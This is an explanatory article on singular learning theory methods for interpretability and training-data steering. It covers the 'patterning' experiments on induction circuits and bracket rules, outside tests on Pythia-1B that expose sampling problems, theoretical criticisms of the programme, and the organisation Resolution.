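Even an accurate influence score only estimates the effect of a tiny change in an example's weight, but a developer who acts on it will probably delete the example or count it twice. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested such larger changes on four open-weight language models with up to 7 billion parameters. They used EK-FAC to find the fine-tuning examples that most influence whether a model declines to answer unanswerable questions, and changed 2.5% of the data.

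Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. But when the researchers kept the questions and replaced the answers with ones that declined to answer, the models declined more often, and the effect was larger than when they did the same to random examples. The scores identified relevant examples but didn't reliably predict the effects of re-weighting them. Luo and colleagues used the BIF only to check how the new answers changed the examples' influence, so their experiment doesn't show whether the BIF would have predicted those effects any better.

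Patterning also changes the weights of training examples, but it starts from a wanted change inside the model instead of a wanted output. George Wang and Daniel Murfet introduced it in *Patterning* in January 2026 and later presented it at ICML 2026. Their method runs the susceptibility calculation backwards. Let dh be a list of small changes to the weights of training examples, dμ the resulting changes in the posterior averages of the chosen observables, and χ the matrix of susceptibilities. Then

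dμ = χ · dh

Usually there are far more examples than observables, so many different changes to the data would produce the same structural change. The pseudoinverse of the matrix, written χ†, picks out the smallest:

dh = χ† · dμ

Here "smallest" means having the lowest sum of squared changes. For example, suppose one head has susceptibilities of 3 and 4 to two tokens, and a researcher wants to raise its observable by 1. Raising either the first token's weight by 0.33 or the second's by 0.25 would do it. The pseudoinverse raises both weights, by 0.12 and 0.16, which gives the same increase (3 × 0.12 + 4 × 0.16 = 1). Its sum of squares is 0.04, compared with 0.11 and 0.0625 for the single-token changes.

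According to the equation, producing a structure that responds only weakly to the data requires a large change in the data, and no re-weighting can produce a structure that doesn't respond at all. Like susceptibilities, the equation holds only for small shifts in the data and describes the posterior, so using it to steer training assumes that SGD finds the solutions the posterior favours.

### Speeding up and suppressing the induction circuit

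Wang and Murfet first applied patterning to the 3-million-parameter transformer whose induction circuit researchers had already located. The second principal component of the model's susceptibilities separates this circuit from the other heads and also gives every training token a score. When the target is a single principal component, the patterning equation reduces to re-weighting tokens by their scores on that component.

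The researchers gave the tokens most strongly associated with induction a weight of 0, 1, 2 or 4 in the training loss. Unrelated tokens kept a weight of 1, and tokens in between got intermediate weights. The researchers trained four models for each setting. To track the circuit's growth, they measured how strongly attention heads attended to the token that had followed an earlier occurrence of the current one.

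A weight of 0 almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming. Weights of 2 and 4 made the circuit form earlier and gave it higher final scores. Models trained with normal weights typically had one induction head and sometimes two, while those trained with a weight of 4 often had three.

The intervention was not perfectly selective, since a weight of 0 also somewhat changed the heads' responses to word endings, numbers and opening brackets. That setting also had the highest loss of the four on the original data. The result was somewhat predictable, because giving no weight to the prediction of repeated sequences provides little training signal for copying them. The experiment did not test a simpler rule, such as re-weighting every token that completes a repeated pair, so it does not show how much the susceptibilities added to what a researcher could have guessed.

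Scoring enough training tokens took about 7.7 billion forward passes (single runs of the model on one sample), roughly 500 times the compute used to train the model. To reduce this, Wang and Murfet suggest training a second model to predict the scores, or intervening only during short critical periods.

Two further experiments in the paper changed the data by hand. Collapsing long runs of spaces in the training text broke up the "spacing fin" that earlier work had found in plots of this model's susceptibilities. Replacing half of the closing curly brackets with runs of up to 50 brackets produced a similar fin for brackets. These results support the premise that changes in the data show up in the susceptibilities, but they don't test the equation.

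A classical influence function can guide a similar intervention. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) used EK-FAC to find the text samples that most affected induction heads in Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. Many of the top samples were highly repetitive, such as LaTeX and XML code. Removing these samples, which made up at most 10% of the data, delayed the heads' formation, and duplicating them sped it up. Removing or duplicating random samples had no such effect. But the heads ended up about equally strong either way. Chen and colleagues conclude that the circuit depends on the training text as a whole and that the most influential samples mainly affect how fast it forms. Wang and Murfet's stronger result is consistent with this, because they removed the credit for induction tokens throughout the training data.

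### Choosing between two rules

The second patterning experiment deals directly with underspecification, using a task from earlier work by V. R. Li and colleagues. Small transformers learn to judge whether a sequence of up to 40 brackets is correctly nested. A model can solve the training examples either by checking the nesting (the Nested rule) or by checking only that there are as many opening as closing brackets (the Equal-Count rule). The rules give different answers only for sequences such as ")(", which have equal counts but are not nested, and the training data contain none of these. Accuracy on such sequences therefore shows which rule a model has learned, since it is close to 1 for models that use Nested and close to 0 for models that use Equal-Count.

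Both rules fit the training data perfectly, so internal model selection favours the rule with the lower LLC. Wang and Murfet therefore looked for training sequences that would raise the LLC of one rule relative to the other. They measured susceptibilities for 1,024 sequences in models that had learned each rule, then ranked the sequences by the difference between the two values. This difference is an approximate solution to the patterning equation.

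Two recognisable types stood out, "almost nested" and "almost equal" sequences. Almost nested sequences are valid except for two extra closing brackets at the end, and Wang and Murfet expected them to raise the LLC of Nested. Almost equal sequences have two brackets too many of one kind, and were expected to raise the LLC of Equal-Count. Wang and Murfet generated about 18,000 to 19,000 new sequences of each type and put several copies of each into the training data in place of other invalid sequences. They then trained 100 models on each of the three datasets.

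| Training data | Predicted effect on LLCs | Measured effect on LLCs | Mean accuracy on distinguishing inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | None | None | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" sequences | Nested rises | Nested rises, Equal-Count hardly changes | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" sequences | Equal-Count rises | Both fall, Nested much more | 0.497 |

With more "almost nested" sequences, everything went as predicted, and all 100 models learned Equal-Count. With more "almost equal" sequences, more models learned Nested, as intended. The added sequences were supposed to cause this by making Equal-Count more complex, but they made both rules simpler, Nested more than Equal-Count.

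In both cases, the rule whose LLC fell relative to the other's became more common, which suggests that SGD follows internal model selection in this task. But patterning also depends on susceptibilities correctly predicting how each LLC will respond, and for the "almost equal" data one of those predictions had the wrong sign. A developer trying to make a harmful solution more complex could get a similarly wrong prediction, and would then succeed only if the gap between the solutions' LLCs still moved in the intended direction.

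Wang and Murfet suggest that the shift was too large for an equation that assumes very small ones. They had removed about two thirds of the original invalid sequences to make room for the new ones. The approximation of using the gap alone could also be responsible, because it solves the equation only if the squares of the two rules' susceptibilities add up to the same total. Suppose the squares add up to 4 for Nested and 1 for Equal-Count, and the products of the two susceptibilities add up to 1.5. Weighting each sequence by its Equal-Count susceptibility minus its Nested one then changes the Nested LLC by 1.5 − 4 = −2.5 and the Equal-Count LLC by 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. Both fall, and Nested falls more, as in the experiment. The opposite weighting raises them by 2.5 and 0.5, which resembles the result for the "almost nested" data.

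If so, the full equation might have given the right answer where the shortcut failed. The paper does not report the values needed to decide between the two explanations. Either way, researchers can catch such errors before retraining by measuring the LLCs of existing models on the altered data, as Wang and Murfet did.

A harder problem for practical use is that the method needed models that had learned each solution. Wang and Murfet had 30 models from the earlier work and could use the excluded sequences to determine which rule each had learned. A developer who suspects that a model has learned a harmful shortcut may have no model with the intended solution to compare it with, and may not know which inputs the two would handle differently.

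## Outside tests, objections and uptake

Timaeus researchers and their collaborators produced most of the evidence for the programme. The main test by outsiders is *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, which Ethan Ji, Wei Wang and Yizhou Sun of the University of California, Los Angeles, released in November 2026. They identified a circuit in a language model without using SLT, then checked whether SLT's measurements identified the same components. They measured the LLC and related quantities rather than susceptibilities or the BIF, but estimating any of these relies on sampling weights near a trained model.

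### Comparing the geometry with a known circuit

The model, Pythia-1B, has a billion parameters and 144 components. These are 128 attention heads and 16 MLPs, which process each position in a text separately. The model's task was to supply the correct closing bracket in strings of nested brackets. Ji and colleagues switched off one component at a time to find the ones the model needed, then used further interventions to work out what each one does. The resulting circuit has 26 components in five stages, which run from encoding each bracket, through tracking the open ones, to producing the right closing bracket.

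As a check, they removed the part of the components' output that encodes the open brackets. Accuracy on new strings fell from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing random parts of the same size left it between 58.4% and 62.6%.

If a component contributes more to a model's predictions, switching it off should change them more, and the data should constrain its weights more tightly. Ji and colleagues tested this with rank correlations, which are 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and around 0 when they are unrelated. They used an estimate of each component's LLC for the final model. For 154 checkpoints saved during training, they used curvature, which is how steeply the loss rises on average when a component's weights move slightly.

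| Quantities compared | Rank correlation |
| --- | --- |
| LLC estimate and effect of switching the component off, final model, bracket strings | 0.64 |
| The same, brackets in natural text | 0.16 |
| Change in a component's curvature and change in its own effect, between checkpoints (median) | 0.51 |
| Change in its curvature and change in the typical effect across all components | 0.50 |
| Change in its curvature and change in a random other component's effect | 0.26 |

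The agreement over time is mostly a trend shared by the whole model, since a component's curvature tracked the typical effect across components almost as well as it tracked its own effect. Some of the agreement is specific to individual components, but a rise in one head's curvature is not enough to safely conclude that the head is taking on a new role.

The 0.64 is also weaker support for SLT than it appears. At the sampling settings used, the LLC estimate ranked the components almost exactly as curvature did, with a correlation of 0.997. Curvature is a long-established measure of how much parameters matter, and calculating it doesn't require SLT.

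Ji and colleagues also counted the directions in which the data constrain a component's weights, a quantity closer to what the LLC is meant to capture. Changes in this count correlated fairly well with changes in effect for the 118 components outside the circuit (0.47), but hardly at all for the 26 inside it (0.09). They attribute this to circuit components growing stronger along directions the data already constrain, which makes the loss rise more steeply in those directions without changing their number.

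The low figure for natural text is harder to interpret. Ji and colleagues had not identified the circuit on natural text, and their sample contained only 177 closing brackets, compared with 5,493 in the bracket strings. The result also depends on how they scaled the changes to the weights. They normally scaled each change to the typical size of the weights in the same matrix. When they used one small absolute scale instead, the correlations rose to 0.86 for bracket strings and 0.56 for natural text. LLC estimates from real models depend on such choices, although the LLC's mathematical definition does not.

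### How far sampling moves the weights

A more serious finding for Timaeus's methods is that SGLD's samples, which are supposed to stay close to the trained model, can end up far from it. Ji and colleagues ran SGLD on Pythia-1B with the standard settings of Timaeus's software library, and the weights typically moved about three or seven times their normal size from their trained values, depending on the step size. All 48 runs with each group of settings ended outside the region where the model's predictions were roughly preserved. Most of the LLC estimates were negative, which makes no sense for an effective number of parameters. The sampler had in effect fine-tuned the model on the bracket strings, so the loss fell below its starting value.

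A stronger penalty on distance doesn't solve the problem. To keep the weights within 5% of their typical size, the penalty γ had to be about 700,000 instead of the standard 100. At that strength, the samples depended almost entirely on the penalty rather than the loss. For their main measurements, Ji and colleagues instead drew small random changes to the weights directly and discarded any that altered the predictions too much.

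Susceptibilities and the BIF use the same kind of samples. If those samples come from damaged models, the results no longer describe small changes around the trained model. Damage could also raise the losses on most examples together, making the responses of different components look more alike than they are.

This doesn't mean the earlier susceptibility results are wrong. Baker and colleagues studied a much smaller model and used γ = 300. With that penalty, a weight that the loss doesn't constrain varies by about 1/√300, or 0.06, around its trained value. Whether 0.06 is small depends on the size of the model's weights, so researchers need to check each model separately. The study recovered the known induction circuit, which is evidence that its samples carried useful information. Even in Pythia-1B, the distant SGLD samples tracked how well researchers could read the distance to the last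 open bracket from the model's activity over training, which none of the local measurements did. But this was a gradual trend, and the samples did not show when the changes occurred.

### Does a low learning coefficient mean a simple function?

The best-known criticism of SLT in the alignment community predates most of this work. In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), the AI safety researcher Joar Skalse argued that the theory doesn't explain why neural networks generalise. A network with 500,000 parameters trained on 50,000 images of handwritten digits usually does well on new images, while a polynomial with 500,000 coefficients would probably do badly. Skalse argued that networks generalise because they favour simple functions, and that this preference comes mainly from the parameter–function map, the rule that turns a setting of the weights into a function. In Skalse's view,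 SLT explains little about this map.

The learning coefficient λ depends on how a model stores a function as well as on the function itself. For example, a model could store a polynomial's coefficient as a weight a or as a³, and both versions can produce the same curves. If the correct coefficient is zero, the squared error is proportional to a² in the first version and a⁶ in the second, so λ falls from 1/2 to 1/6. Skalse used this freedom to construct a 15-parameter polynomial model that satisfies the theory's assumptions but is biased toward a less plausible curve over a simpler one.

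Liam Carroll, who had written an introduction to SLT, replied that the example was pathological and that low learning coefficients are probably associated with simplicity in practice. Skalse agreed with both points but maintained that the second is an extra assumption about neural networks, not a consequence of the theory.

Another SLT researcher wrote that the theory comes close to explaining how models with too many parameters can generalise at all, but is far from explaining why neural networks in particular do so on real data. Skalse replied that this was exactly the criticism. The researcher also said that the theory was, at that point, mainly useful for understanding phase transitions and emerging structure.

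This affects the position paper's argument about misaligned shortcuts. A rule such as "refuse if one of fifty words appears" is simple to state in English, but its LLC depends on how a transformer implements it.

Skalse's other main objection was that SLT's theorems describe the limit of infinite data, where classical theory already shows that well-behaved learners generalise. Proponents of SLT replied that whether the formulas hold at realistic sample sizes is an empirical question, and that the free-energy formula had worked surprisingly well with little data in a toy model. Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, took a middle position. He said that SLT satisfactorily explains generalisation for Bayesian learners, whose expected error on new data is about λ/n, but that most people who work on deep learning want answers to other questions.

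### Bayesian learning and gradient descent

One of those questions is whether a theory of Bayesian learning applies to networks trained by gradient descent. One of SLT's defenders wrote that "SLT is not yet a theory of deep learning" and thought the gap between the theory and gradient descent was probably bigger than Skalse did. Another pointed to networks that can learn a general method for modular addition (adding numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock) but sometimes memorise the answers instead. Skalse replied that a Bayesian learner would also sometimes memorise them, so one would need to know whether gradient descent does so more often.

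The physicist Ard Louis (2024) describes a hypothesis that a network's preferences come mainly from the parameter–function map, and that the training method causes only minor deviations from Bayesian behaviour. Bayesian inference on infinitely wide networks generalises fairly similarly to ordinary training, which supports the hypothesis. But similar accuracy on ordinary test data doesn't show that the two methods choose the same solution when several fit the data equally well.

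Carroll and three colleagues studied the choice of solution more directly in their 2025 paper on transient structure. They trained small transformers to infer a linear function from examples in the input and apply it to a new case. When the training data contained an intermediate variety of functions, the models first behaved like ridge regression, a general method that works for any linear function, and later specialised in the particular functions they had been trained on. This order matches internal model selection, since the specialised solution had a lower loss and a higher LLC. In this case the simpler solution was also the more general one, the reverse of the concern about simple shortcuts in the position paper. All four had also co-written the position paper.

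The order in which a network learns is weak evidence, however, because gradient descent can produce a similar order for its own reasons. *Math for AI safety*, by the mathematician Lionel Levine, explains this with deep linear networks. When training starts from small, suitably aligned weights, each pattern in the data develops separately. If s is the strength of a pattern and a is how much of it the network has learned, then

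τ · da/dt = 2a(s − a)

where τ sets the speed of training. Suppose τ is 1 and every a starts at 0.001. A pattern of strength 1 is half learned at about time 3.5, and one of strength 0.5 at about time 6.2. The loss falls in steps as each pattern appears, and nothing in the calculation refers to a posterior.

Levine calls it "a central open question" whether SLT's account predicts the solutions that gradient descent selects. Nobody has proved that it does, even for deep linear networks. Between drops in the loss, the network sits near a saddle, a point from which the loss can still fall in some directions. The usual definition of the LLC doesn't apply there, because it requires a minimum. Levine asks mathematicians to find a suitable replacement and to prove or refute that it rises each time the loss drops. Levine, who thanks Hoogland of Timaeus in the acknowledgements, adds that the theory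 doesn't guarantee that the selected solution is the intended one.

The patterning experiment on bracket rules is better evidence than learning order, because changing the data shifted both the rules' relative LLCs and the rule that SGD learned. But changing the data also changes the gradients at every training step, which could explain why SGD learned a different rule. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need a case where the LLCs and the training dynamics give different predictions about which rule SGD will learn.

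### Do the measurements need singular learning theory?

In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, the mathematician Dmitry Vaintrob accepts the Bayesian framework but doubts that SLT's formulas describe real networks. Vaintrob is enthusiastic about Timaeus's experiments, calls Baker and colleagues' susceptibility work elegant, and looked forward to the work on influence functions. But Vaintrob argues that none of these are "properly SLT results", because they use general links between statistical physics and Bayesian learning that would hold without the theory's account of singularities.

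The doubt concerns symmetries that are only approximate. In the earlier toy model, the best settings form the curve ab = 6 and λ is 1/2. Suppose a small imperfection makes the loss rise along this curve with a curvature of one billionth. There is now a single best point, and λ is 1 in the limit of infinite data. But a learner would need roughly a billion examples before the difference affected its behavior, and with fewer it would behave as if λ were still 1/2. The theorem is correct but applies only at sample sizes the learner never reaches. Vaintrob argues that in large networks, the number of examples needed to guarantee the theory's predictions can in the worst case grow exponentially with the number of parameters.

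Vaintrob concedes that far less data may be enough in practice, but gives two examples where it seems not to be. In the first, networks learning modular addition behave as if each neuron's weights were drawn at random from a common distribution. This collective effect, rather than a basin around a singular point, determines the main part of the free energy. The second example is the approximation of a large weight matrix by a product of two smaller ones. SLT's prediction requires a clear gap between the important directions in the matrix and the negligible ones. In real networks, importance declines gradually, so SLT predicts the wrong rate at which free energy grows with the amount of data.

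The measurements on Pythia-1B support this last point. Ji and colleagues found no gap between constrained and unconstrained directions in the model's components. At the upper end of the range they tested, making the measurement a hundred times more sensitive increased the count of constrained directions about fifteenfold. A component's LLC estimate therefore depends on how sensitive the measurement is. Researchers can still compare components at the same setting, but the free-energy calculation uses a fixed LLC difference between two solutions. If that difference changes with the amount of data, the point at which one solution overtakes the other changes too.

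Vaintrob's objection therefore weakens the programme's prediction of which solution wins, including the position paper's warning about shortcuts. Susceptibilities and the BIF, whose main weakness is sampling, are largely unaffected because their covariance formula doesn't require singularities.

### Use on physical data

Most applications of these tools have been to language models, but Hitchcock and colleagues have extended susceptibilities to data from physics. Besides the grid experiment, they trained a transformer to predict the motion of particles that fall and collide in a box. This kind of data has no second source to mix in, so they gave more weight to states with a larger total collision force. If ψ is the collision force in a state, the susceptibility becomes

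χ = −Cov_w(φ, Cov_x(ψ, loss))

The inner covariance, taken over the data, measures whether states with stronger collisions have higher losses. The outer covariance, taken over samples of the weights, relates this to the observable φ. Once the samples exist, testing another physical property takes little extra work.

The researchers' observable was the loss when only the attention heads' weights vary. They chose it because the heads carry information between particles. Early in training the susceptibility was positive, so more collisions in the data would have raised this loss. It turned negative at about the time the model's errors on colliding particles dropped sharply. When all the weights varied, the susceptibility stayed flat.

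The grid experiment also depended on the choice of sites. Overall susceptibility mainly reflected how well the model fitted grids of different densities, and only the sites that had to be filled gave a useful prediction of the retraining result. Simpler measures based on losses and gradients predicted that result less clearly, although one showed a partly similar pattern. In both experiments the researchers knew which feature mattered before they measured it, but someone looking for an unknown flaw in a language model often does not. The researchers also did not systematically test how the sampler's settings affect the results.

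This is a new use of the method but not independent confirmation. Rohan Hitchcock did the work at the University of Melbourne and CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. He and Hoogland had earlier written a paper on sampling, and he now works at Resolution. The largest applications also come from the original group. Ji and colleagues cite two studies that used SLT-based methods, one on Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and the other on a 9-billion-parameter reward model (a model that scores answers during training). Murfet is an author of both.

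### From Timaeus to Resolution

This research is now part of a broader plan at Resolution, a larger organisation. Its founders include Murfet, Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi from Timaeus, as well as Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, and two members of the institute's alignment team. They hope to raise $100–150 million at first and to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. They launched it as Sequent but renamed it two weeks later because a software verification company already had that name. The new name refers partly to the resolution of singularities, the technique mathematicians use to calculate learning coefficients by hand.

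SLT is less central to the new organisation than it was to Timaeus. The founders list it under learning theory, one of five research areas. The others are scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems whose work people can't easily check), heuristic arguments, game theory and the study of model personas. They describe the five areas as bets that could all fail. In their view, SLT may show when and where to intervene in training, but it can't determine what behaviour to aim for, and they look to scalable oversight for that.

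The founders say that the two teams are joining forces and that other Timaeus researchers are joining too. They do not say whether Timaeus will continue as a separate organisation.
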